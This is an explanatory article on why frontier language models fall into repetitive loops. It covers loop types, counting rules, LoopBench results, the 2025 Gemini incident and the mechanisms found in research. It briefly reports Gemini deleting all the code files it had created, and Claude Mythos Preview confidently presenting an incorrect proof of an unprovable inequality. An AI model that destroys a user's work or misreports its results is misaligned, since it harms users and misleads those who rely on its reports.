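# Why frontier language models still fall into repetitive loops despite safeguards

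## What counts as a loop, and where safeguards act

A repetitive loop is a failure in which a language model's output keeps returning to the same content and makes no further progress. In the summer of 2025, Google's chatbot Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times after several failed attempts to fix a bug in a user's code, PC Gamer reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers similar output in other users' sessions from June to early August. Logan Kilpatrick, Google's product lead for AI Studio, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" on August 7, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025).

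In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace looping to early large language models and report that it grew milder as models and their training data improved. They write that it returned with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought (the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem) before they answer. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, still loop in some conditions. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) recorded no loops from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, on a mathematics contest, but recorded some from both on tasks chosen to provoke them.

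### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The longer text is the input for the next step, so any repetition the model produces becomes part of its later input.

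The conversion from scores to probabilities depends on a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

or, put more briefly, pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature (T) of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to about 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 51% at T = 2. A lower temperature therefore favours the highest-scoring token, while a higher one makes the others more likely. Duan and colleagues tested open models at 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, which fairly represents the range in use.

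As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to always choose the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should in principle give the same output for the same prompt every time, but the computation is not perfectly repeatable. Pipis and colleagues ran one model greedily five times from the same starting text and got two different continuations.

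Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits. In the three-token example, it is 1.20 bits at T = 1 and 0.64 bits at T = 0.5. It would be zero if one token were certain. Duan and colleagues saw entropy drop towards zero when a loop began.

A model ends its output by generating a special end token, which is a candidate at every step. If the end token is never chosen, generation continues until it reaches a length limit, which Pipis and colleagues set at 30,000 tokens for reasoning models. Each repetition in a loop lengthens the model's input, so no step exactly repeats an earlier one. Unlike a computer program stuck on one line, the model can therefore leave the loop at any token, though the probability of doing so is very low.

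### Kinds of loop

A verbatim loop repeats the same words or digits exactly, as when Gemini wrote 86 copies of one sentence. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress such loops, describes them as most visible in long chats and in small models that people run on their own machines.

In a numerical loop, the repeated material consists of digits. Duan and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. The model correctly worked out that the digits recur every 192 places, but then began repeating a much shorter block.

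A statement loop repeats sentences or whole passages of reasoning. On a puzzle about the shortest path through a grid, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash wrote "Wait, I'm wrong", recounted its steps, got 15 + 4 = 19 again, and wrote "Wait, I'm wrong" again. The name refers to the size of the repeated unit. Many statement loops are verbatim, but a loop can continue despite small changes in wording.

In a semantic loop, the model repeats an idea in different words. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, a contest problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs. The model explained that each pair forms a word in alphabetical order, then kept rephrasing that explanation. Later in the same answer, it repeated one statement word for word until the end. Duan and colleagues found the same sequence in the statement loops they examined, and describe the model as caught in a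 "semantic attractor" before the wording starts to repeat. An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that a model tends to reach from many starting points and then stays in.

The last kind, the action loop, occurs in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent in an action loop repeats the same step or cycle of steps. It might run a failing test, read the error message, and run the test again without changing any code. The text around each step can differ every time, so an action loop may contain little verbatim repetition.

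### What is not a loop

Loops differ from gibberish, which is text without sense and need not repeat anything. A loop can consist entirely of grammatical sentences, each of which would be reasonable if it appeared once.

Long but useful reasoning is harder to tell apart from a loop, because reasoning models often correct errors by going back over a step. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts output as "persistent looping" only if it falls into recurring wording and runs to the length limit without ending by itself. This definition excludes deliberate restatements, as well as an equation that appears twice before the output ends normally.

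A model may also keep reconsidering until it reaches its token limit, without settling into a fixed wording. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* classifies such cases as excessive reflection, separate from loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) lists them separately as "endless" runs but includes them in its total for "doom looping", so the two papers' totals cover different things. Under the definition used here, an endless run is a semantic loop if it keeps going over the same idea, and just slow if each pass adds something. A person or another model has to read the text to decide which it is.

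Some tasks require repetition. The decimal digits of 1 ÷ 193 repeat every 192 places, so a correct answer to 250 places must repeat the first 58 digits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, a full list of moves for 20 disks has 1,048,575 entries but at most 120 distinct moves.

Duan and colleagues count an output in their arithmetic tasks as a numerical loop only when the repeating digits fill more than 500 tokens because, they write, no task asks for more than 500 digits. But one of their printed sample questions asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so the correct decimals are 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping for answering correctly. One question hardly changes their overall results, but it shows how easily a sensible threshold can count legitimate output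 as a loop.

### Two counting rules

A loop rate is the share of outputs that count as loops under a stated rule. Pipis and colleagues count a reasoning model's answer as a loop if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They also tried a looser rule, 10 tokens appearing 10 times. With greedy decoding on contest mathematics, the loop rate of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, was 4% under the strict rule and 49% under the loose one. When the researchers read answers that only the loose rule had flagged, nearly all were false positives, such as calculations that repeated an algebraic expression for good reason.

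Changing the rule for what counts as a loop can reverse a comparison between models. OpenThinker3-1.5B had a lower loop rate than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another small reasoning model, under the strict rule (30% against 49%) but a higher one under the loose rule (84% against 74%).

The company Liquid AI uses a more sensitive test. Its *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) defines a loop as a section that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. It is unclear whether the 60-character minimum applies to one copy of the section or to the whole stretch of repeated text.

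Suppose a model is adding up a bill. It writes "Wait, let me add the numbers again" eight times in a row, then adds them correctly and ends its answer.

A 35-character sentence repeated eight times is a loop under Liquid AI's rule. The eight copies fill 287 characters, well over the 60-character minimum. If the minimum applies to a single repeated section instead of the total, the text still qualifies, because two adjacent copies form a 71-character section that occurs four times.

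The eight copies of the sentence are not a loop under the rule of Pipis and colleagues, which requires a 30-token sequence to appear at least 20 times. If each of the sentence's seven words, its comma and its full stop is one token, the eight copies total 72 tokens. No 30-token sequence appears in them more than five times, even if overlapping sequences count. The model would have to write the sentence 23 times to reach 20 appearances. Gemini's 86 copies of "I am a disgrace" are a loop under both rules.

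Other tests classify the example differently. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* would not count it as a loop, however many copies there were, because the answer ended by itself. *LoopGuard* (2026) looks for text that compresses very well and in which fewer than 20% of the tokens are unique. The repeated passage has nine distinct tokens out of 72, or 12.5%, so it meets the condition on unique tokens when measured alone, but a long answer that also contains plenty of ordinary reasoning might not.

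The two rules differ in strictness partly because they serve different purposes. Liquid AI looks for loops to find the token where each one starts and train the model on that token, so it has reason to catch short ones. Pipis and colleagues wanted to measure a rate, which false positives would have inflated. Their stricter rule can miss long cycles, because a passage of more than 1,500 tokens cannot occur 20 times in a 30,000-token answer. Both rules can also miss semantic loops, since a paraphrase changes the tokens. Loop rates from either rule are therefore best read as rates of verbatim repetition, which leave out an unknown number of semantic loops.

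### Where safeguards act

Duan and colleagues sort the established remedies by where they intervene: in the training data, in the training itself, or in decoding, when the model chooses each token. *Don't Repeat Yourself* lists several standard decoding controls, including repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens already used, and a stricter control that prevents any sequence of a given length from appearing twice. All of these controls work on tokens and have no direct access to meaning.

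Two more kinds of safeguard act once the model has started writing. A monitor checks the output as the model produces it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that repetition appears in the text only after the loop has completed its first cycle. Some monitors therefore also read the model's internal activity.

Agents also have a harness, the software that feeds the model its input, runs its tools and controls when the agent stops. A harness can compare each tool call with earlier ones and block repeats, but here too some repetition is legitimate, such as when an agent checks every minute whether a long job has finished. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, a guide to one such harness, the guard against repeated calls is off by default because strict settings can block calls the agent needs to make.

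| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does | Loops it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Before training | Remove duplicate and repetitive text from the material the model learns from | Verbatim loops |
| Training | Before release | Lowers the probability of continuations that start or prolong a loop | Any kind for which developers can collect examples |
| Token choice | At every token | Adjusts temperature, penalises tokens already used, or blocks repeated sequences | Verbatim loops, including numerical ones |
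| Monitoring of the text | During generation | Looks for repetition or its warning signs, then stops or redirects the output | Verbatim and statement loops; semantic loops only if the monitor goes beyond matching words |
| Limits on the agent | Between steps | Block repeated tool calls, or cap the number of steps | Action loops |

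## How often frontier models loop within one answer

The most direct measurements of looping in leading models come from LoopBench, which Duan and colleagues published in January 2026. They had noticed that loops tend to occur in calculations carried to hundreds of digits and in puzzles where each step depends on many earlier ones. LoopBench has 100 problems for each of seven tasks. The three arithmetic tasks are square roots, long division, and finding roots by Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. The other four tasks are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, shortest paths through a grid, and puzzles in which people work out hidden numbers from what others admit they do not know.

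OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the problems. The researchers removed any that a model could answer from memory and kept those that need a long derivation, typically more than 100 steps. Every problem comes with an instruction to work "without skipping any steps or omitting any intermediate quantities".

For comparison, they ran the same models on two ordinary tests: the 30 problems of AIME 2025 (an American mathematics contest for school students) and 200 questions from SuperGPQA (a graduate-level exam covering 285 disciplines).

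### Rates on LoopBench and on ordinary tests

The table shows the LoopBench results for models the researchers ran through an API, the interface developers use to send requests to a company's model. "Thinking" means the model wrote a chain of thought before it answered. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are DeepSeek's names for its thinking and non-thinking modes.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Combined |
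|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.71% | 0.00% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.43% | 0.00% | 7.43% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.00% | 1.28% | 12.28% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.72% | 0.57% | 8.29% |
| Qwen-Plus, thinking | 14.00% | 1.14% | 15.14% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16.00% | 0.29% | 16.29% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 15.00% | 1.14% | 16.14% |
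| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 16.43% | 0.29% | 16.72% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | 18.57% | 4.86% | 23.43% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 19.43% | 1.37% | 20.80% |

With thinking on, Claude looped on 33 of the 700 problems and Gemini on 37, a difference too small to rank them. MiMo-V2-Flash looped on 164.

On AIME and SuperGPQA, neither Claude nor Gemini looped, with or without thinking. The other models in the table rarely did. DeepSeek-Reasoner looped on one AIME problem, and MiMo-V2-Flash looped on one SuperGPQA question with thinking and two without.

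The true rate could be above zero even with no loops in 230 questions. If a model loops on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no loops in 230 is (1 − p)²³⁰, assuming one run per question. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.3%, so the results rule out rates much higher than that but would fit a rate of, say, 0.5%.

Thinking raised the rate of statement loops in all six models, though in Claude and Gemini only from zero to two problems out of 700. But it lowered the rate of numerical loops in every model except DeepSeek's.

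### Why most of the loops are numerical

Of Gemini's 37 loops with thinking on, 35 were numerical. If all 35 occurred in the 300 arithmetic problems, Gemini looped on about 12% of those problems. By the same calculation, MiMo-V2-Flash looped on about 43%. The combined rates therefore understate how often models loop on long arithmetic and overstate how often Claude and Gemini loop on the puzzles.

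Numerical loops do not depend on reasoning training. Duan and colleagues also tested open models at several stages of training, and Qwen3-14B had about the same numerical loop rate before any reasoning training (20.57%) as after it (21.99%). But its statement loop rate rose from 0.19% to 5.43%. Some small reasoning models looped far more often, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a rate of 44.86% for statement loops alone.

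Larger models also seem prone to numerical loops. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less than smaller ones of the same family, while Duan and colleagues found no clear link with size. The findings may differ because size affects the two kinds of loop differently. In the LoopBench results for Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10.43% in the 8B model to 5.43% in the 14B and 4.29% in the 32B, but numerical loops rose from 18.86% to 21.99% and 26.43%. Pipis and colleagues used contest mathematics, which seldom calls for hundreds of digits, so they probably saw mostly statement loops.

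Duan and colleagues attribute numerical loops to long expansions in which digits naturally recur. Research on copying helps explain why recurring digits are a problem. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce strings of text exactly. All the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed on a substantial share of the strings, although the strings were well within the models' input limits. The researchers conjecture that a model looks for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and continues as that passage did, rather than keeping count of its place in the original.

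That method breaks down when similar passages have different continuations. The decimal expansion of 1 ÷ 193 begins

0.005181347150259067357512953…

The digits 51 occur twice here, followed by 8 the first time and by 2 the second. Suppose a model writing out this expansion picks each digit by matching only the last two. When it reaches the second 51, it may write 8, as it did after the first. It then repeats the same 19 digits and arrives back at 51. If it writes 8 each time, it loops through 19 digits of a number whose real cycle is 192 digits long. Real models can match many more than two digits, but a long expansion also offers many more chances for a false match.

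Wen and colleagues repeated a short block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then altered tokens at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less accurately three frontier models copied the string. This measures copying accuracy, not how often models loop, so its link to LoopBench is an inference. It does show that leading models still had the underlying weakness in mid-2026.

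A model that loses track of a repetitive sequence can also produce too little text instead of looping. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) records three attempts by Qwen3.5 to copy a string of 300 identical characters. One ran too long, one stopped early and one was empty.

### What the benchmark measures

LoopBench is a stress test, so a rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of everyday answers contain loops. The instruction not to skip steps makes the test more demanding. A correct description of the pattern would be enough to answer one sample problem, a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, but the instruction encourages the model to write out every move.

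A more serious problem is that some of the puzzles have no solution. Duan and colleagues print one sample for each of the four puzzle tasks, and two of those samples are impossible. In one, a model must find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) while avoiding every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by exactly 1, so any path from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 must pass through a sum of 3, where every point is an obstacle.

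In the other, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid. Each can see the other three numbers in their row, and all know that every row adds up to 50. They can each find their own number at once by subtracting those three from 50, yet the puzzle's premise is that nobody knows their number for 35 rounds.

At least one of the statement loops that Duan and colleagues print began with a question of this sort. Qwen3-32B had to determine which of twelve people were lying. It found two possible answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. Both satisfy all twelve statements, so the model had solved the puzzle. But the question is worded as if there were only one answer, and the model wrote that it "must have made a mistake", looked for another approach, found the same two answers and started again.

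Duan and colleagues describe filters for the number of digits and the length of the reasoning, but not for whether a solution exists, so the share of impossible puzzles is unknown. Statement loop rates on LoopBench therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when a question has no acceptable answer. This behavior is worth measuring because users ask flawed questions too, but it is different from difficulty with long reasoning. The impossible puzzles matter most for the results of the small open models, which have high statement loop rates. They can have inflated the totals for Claude and Gemini only slightly, since each had two statement loops with thinking on and none with it off.

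The numerical rates also have problems. The counting rule can flag a correct answer, as with the square root of 99,980,001. Its threshold is also measured in tokens, and some models pack up to three digits into one token. A run of 600 repeating digits would count as a loop for a model that writes one digit per token, but not for one that writes three. Comparisons between the API models and the open models need further caution because Duan and colleagues used the default settings for the API models but chose the settings for the open ones.

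In Duan and colleagues' table, only four of the eight results for proprietary models outside the Gemini and Claude series exceed 15% on numerical loops, although the paper says most of these models do. The four are both results for MiMo-V2-Flash and those for Qwen-Plus and Doubao without thinking. Doubao with thinking is at 15.00%, and the remaining three are lower. The claim would be true of the combined rate, which exceeds 15% in six of the eight.

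### The Gemini loops of 2025

Users also run into loops outside benchmarks. In the best-known case, according to PC Gamer, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet, the universe and "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The answer restated one idea in different words before it repeated a single sentence verbatim, the same order that researchers have found in statement loops on reasoning problems.

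Engadget describes a June 2025 screenshot in which Gemini wrote that it had made so many mistakes that it could no longer be trusted, then deleted all the code files it had created. Such self-criticism is not necessarily a loop.

These reports show that a leading commercial chatbot looped in ordinary use, on coding tasks that nobody had designed to cause loops. They can't tell us how often this happens, because people post the strangest answers they receive and nobody knows how many ordinary ones go unposted.

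Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that Google had already shipped updates to address it but was still working on a complete fix. The figure is a loose upper limit, since it would fit both 9,000 affected requests per million and ten. It is also unclear whether "traffic" means requests, conversations or users. Still, a rate below 1% is compatible with the absence of loops in Gemini's 230 answers on AIME and SuperGPQA.

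### Evidence on models of 2026

All the models in the LoopBench table date from 2025, and none are proprietary models from OpenAI or xAI. The 2026 papers on copying cover newer models but do not measure loops, so neither they nor LoopBench give a loop rate for the current flagship model from OpenAI, Google, xAI or DeepSeek.

*ExpConCAD* (August 2026) presents a system that turns a written description of an object into a computer-aided design. When the system ran on Qwen3.5-27B, 10% of samples ended in a loop that filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle. The rate was 8.5% in a version without the system's store of past experience. There were no such loops with GPT-5. The paper links the loops to the limits of Qwen's reasoning on hard cases. The result suggests that a model well below the frontier can loop often on useful work that does not involve hundreds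 of digits, while a leading model from the year before does the same work without looping to the limit.

Anthropic has published a rate for one narrow kind of circular output. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning leads to one word or number but the model writes another. It notes the error, tries again and repeats the mistake, often with expressions of frustration. In most cases it eventually recovers, but sometimes it stops trying and returns nothing, such as an empty list.

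Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and that it was roughly 70% less frequent when training Mythos Preview than when training Claude Opus 4.6. Its February system card for Opus 4.6 already had a section on the behaviour. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to reach an appreciable level in real use. The estimate is not an overall loop rate, because it excludes numerical loops and most statement loops. It also can't be compared with the LoopBench figures, which come from finished models on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

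The same system card describes a longer episode, in which Mythos Preview was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. It soon identified the problem as underspecified but attempted a proof anyway, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued after claiming to give up. It then turned to a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero, and went through that approach 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof. A rule that counts only output cut off at the length limit would miss this case.

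## How a loop starts and why it persists

Loops tend to start when a model fails to find the next useful step but can easily repeat an earlier one. They persist because each repetition makes the next more likely. The best evidence on how they start comes from Pipis and colleagues, who measured looping in open reasoning models and then reproduced it in small models they trained themselves. Duan and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens inside a model during a loop.

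### Size, teachers and difficulty

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. With greedy decoding, the version of R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 49% for the version with 7 billion and 37% for the version with 32 billion.

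Developers made these models by distillation, which trains a smaller student model on text generated by a larger teacher. In another family, the researchers compared two students with their teacher, QwQ-32B. The teacher looped in 4% of its answers, OpenThinker3-7B in 10% and OpenThinker3-1.5B in 30%. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would give every token the same probability as the teacher does, and would loop just as rarely. The researchers therefore attribute the extra loops to errors in learning, which are differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learns.

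To test the effect of difficulty, they ranked the 15 problems of each exam by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but two Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A model has to solve a problem before it can get stuck this way, so easy problems gave these models more chances to loop. Difficulty is therefore a common cause of loops but not the only one.

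To compare student and teacher at a single point in an answer, the researchers took OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs, cut it just before the final loop, and had both models continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a useful insight into the problem. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. Both models were continuing the same text, so the difference came from how much probability each gave to useful next steps.

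### Why a hard step loses to an easy one

Suppose a model writing a proof can either take the next useful step or restate something it has already written. Restating is easy to learn because the material is already in the text. The useful step differs from proof to proof, and the model may be unable to tell which of several plausible steps is right.

Pipis and colleagues state this idea mathematically in their Proposition 3.1. They assume n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own useful step. In every situation, the next step in the training text is the useful one with probability 1 − p and the easy one with probability p. The model cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them, q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful steps.

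Training adjusts these probabilities to minimise the average of −log q over the steps that the training text actually takes. That average is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where the sum runs over the n useful steps, and q₀ and all the qᵢ together add up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another cannot reduce L any further. This requires p/q₀ and every (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) to equal the same constant, μ. It follows that q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). These n + 1 probabilities add up to 1/μ, which must equal one, so μ = 1 and

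q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

A model that cannot tell the situations apart can only match how often each step occurs overall. The easy step is the same in every situation, so it keeps its full probability, while the probability of a useful step is divided among the different useful steps. The number n counts the step that is right in the current situation and the ones the model confuses with it.

If p = 0.3, the training text contains the easy step 30% of the time and the useful step 70% of the time. With n = 2, each useful step has a probability of 0.35, so greedy decoding still picks one of them. With n = 3, each has a probability of about 0.23, so greedy decoding picks the easy step.

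More generally, the easy step becomes the most likely choice once n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p were only 0.1, it would take ten candidates instead of three. The amount of restating and backtracking in the training text therefore matters, and reasoning models learn from text with a lot of both. The researchers suggest this is one reason the Qwen and Phi-4 reasoning models loop heavily, while instruction-tuned models from the same families, which answer without a long chain of thought, barely loop.

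Choosing the easy step creates a loop only if it leads back to the same choice. After restating the problem, the model still faces the hard step, and if its probabilities have not changed, it will restate the problem again under greedy decoding. The researchers call this "risk aversion", although the term describes only how the probabilities work out, not a motive.

The proposition describes an extreme case, because real models can usually distinguish the candidates to some degree. It also treats a step as a single choice, whereas a model writes each step token by token. If all the useful steps began with "So" and the easy one began with "Wait", then "So" would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would choose it, however large n was. The result gives a reason why loops start but doesn't predict when a particular model will enter one.

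### The star-graph experiment

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle in which every step is one token and they knew the correct probabilities. The puzzle uses a star graph, a diagram in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central point, the root. An additional starting point connects only to the root. The model receives a list of the connections and the label of a goal at the end of one path, and must write out a walk from the start to the goal.

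The researchers trained a model with about 85 million parameters on 2 million example walks. At each point, the walk moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every point except the root has only one way forward, so moving forward from those points is easy to learn. At the root, the model has to work out which path ends at the goal.

With five paths, a model that cannot tell them apart should give each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the jump back 0.3, so greedy decoding should alternate between the start and the root. The trained model often did this when each path was four steps long. Some walks eventually escaped, but only 5.48% reached the goal, fewer than the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

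When the paths were only two steps long, the model learned to choose the right one, reached the goal almost every time, and did not loop with greedy decoding. The jump back was just as common in its training text as before, so the earlier looping came from the difficulty of the choice at the root. This is stronger evidence than comparing hard and easy contest problems, which can differ in many other ways.

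The researchers also used the short paths to test the effect of model size. They made the task slightly harder by drawing the labels from a larger set, then trained models with 12 layers, 2 layers and 1 layer. (A layer is one of the stages of computation that each token passes through in turn.) With greedy decoding, the 12-layer model never jumped back from the root to the start. The 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk on average, and the 1-layer model about 53 times.

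The small models also assigned more probability to the jump back than the proposition predicts. Over all visits to the root, that probability averaged 0.47 for the 2-layer model and 0.75 for the 1-layer model, compared with 0.3 in the training walks. Looping walks visit the root more often and so count more in these averages, but the averages were still 0.36 and 0.53 when every walk counted equally. The researchers suspect that small models overlearn the jump back because it is common and simple.

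The researchers later corrected the paper because a padding error had affected the training of these small models. They retrained the models and reached the same main conclusions, but some star-graph results in earlier copies are out of date.

### Mistakes that come back

A loop can also start when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the root if the goal was not there. At the root, the model only had to learn to give each path a probability of 20%.

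The trained model came close to this, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the root. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, even when its lead is tiny, so the model kept trying paths that had already failed. It took its most-visited path an average of 11.84 times per walk and reached the goal in 44.43% of walks. At higher temperatures it reached the goal about 99% of the time, because small errors have little effect when the choice is random.

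Pipis and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its own earlier choices by looking at the path it ranked second, which greedy decoding never chooses. That path was the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with 80% for the top-ranked path, so copying cannot explain all of the persistence. In this setting, making the training walks slightly favour paths they had not yet tried removed the bias, and greedy loops disappeared.

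OpenThinker3-1.5B showed similar behaviour on a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake that implied the last digit had to be 0, which was not one of the available digits. It flagged the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake five more times. When the researchers cut the answer at the first contradiction and had the teacher model continue with greedy decoding, the teacher corrected the mistake every time.

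In this case the teacher strongly favoured the right step, so tiny errors among equally good options cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers built a ten-path version of the puzzle that combines a hard choice with recurring errors. The training walks take the right path 50% of the time and four of the wrong ones 12.5% of the time each. At first, the model may be unable to tell any of the ten apart. Once it has tried a wrong path and returned, however, it can recognise that path, and the training walks retake such a path 12.5% of the time. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each, so the path that has just failed is now the most probable single choice.

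This is the researchers' interpretation, but it fits their results. With greedy decoding, the model visited its most-visited path an average of 16.89 times per walk and reached the goal in only 15% of walks.

Later in its answer to the divisibility problem, the student fell into a second loop, repeatedly listing the same sums. When the researchers cut the text there and had the teacher continue, all five of its greedy continuations fell into the same loop, although it had not looped when continuing from the earlier point. The student's repetitive text between the two points may have caused the teacher to loop, but the later step may also have been harder for it.

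### From repeated ideas to repeated words

Duan and colleagues studied the internal states of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, during loops. These states are long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes each token and uses to compute the scores for the next one. The researchers averaged the states over each sentence and grouped sentences with similar averages into 200 clusters. In the statement loops they examined, the model was cycling through the same few clusters before its wording began to repeat.

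One such cluster contained the sentences "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". These are similar but need not express the same idea, so the clusters show that the model was returning to the same kind of sentence. This is slightly weaker evidence than a repeated argument would be.

The researchers also compared 50 looping answers with 50 normal ones. Just before the wording began to repeat, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, and the model gave them an unusually large share of its attention (the weight it places on each earlier token when computing the next one). The model is often uncertain what to write at the points where these words appear. The researchers conclude that the shift in attention helps cause the loop, but being stuck on a hard step might cause the model both to write "Wait" more often and to loop. Either way, the pattern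 fits the account of Pipis and colleagues, in which a model facing a hard step may return to earlier material because that is easier.

### How the loop closes

When a model starts to repeat its wording exactly, the probability of the next repeated token eventually rises close to one. In the models that Duan and colleagues studied, entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell suddenly. Pipis and colleagues saw a more gradual change in OpenThinker3-1.5B, whose probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became more concentrated on a few tokens as it continued.

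When the probability of repeating each token is close to one, small changes in it greatly affect how long a loop lasts. If a model that samples its tokens is repeating a 30-token sentence, and each token has a 99% chance of following the loop, the model has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance of completing another copy. It will write about 3 more copies on average before leaving the loop. At 99.9% per token it will write about 33 more, and at 99.99% about 333. With greedy decoding, a loop can continue at much lower probabilities because the model always picks the top-ranked token, even if that token's probability is only 40%.

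The model's internal states also become almost identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the states at the same token in each cycle, such as the "But" that opened each repeated paragraph. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity rose with each cycle to nearly 1.0, and the distance between the states shrank towards zero. The text added with each cycle therefore barely changes the states that determine the next token.

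Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the same word after the same text should produce a similar state. The finding describes a model that has settled into a loop but does not show what keeps it there.

The researchers point to attention to explain why loops persist. In both models, attention formed a V shape, with most of the weight on the first few tokens of the text and on the most recent 128 or so. This works well in ordinary writing, where recent text is usually the most relevant. In a loop, however, the recent text consists of copies, and the researchers found that the weight on repeated tokens kept growing as the loop went on. More attention to the copies makes the next copy more probable, and that copy then becomes part of the recent text.

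The researchers observed the attention weights but did not change them, so they have not shown that the V shape sustains the loop. The V shape also cannot fully explain loops in which the repeated passage is longer than 128 tokens, because the matching words in the previous copy lie outside the recent stretch. To reproduce such a passage exactly, a model needs some way to locate the corresponding position in the earlier copy.

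### Where self-reinforcement comes from

Repetition does not have to reinforce itself. In the star-graph puzzle with four-step paths, Pipis and colleagues recorded the probability of jumping back each time the model returned to the root. In models trained only on normal walks, this probability did not increase with the number of previous returns.

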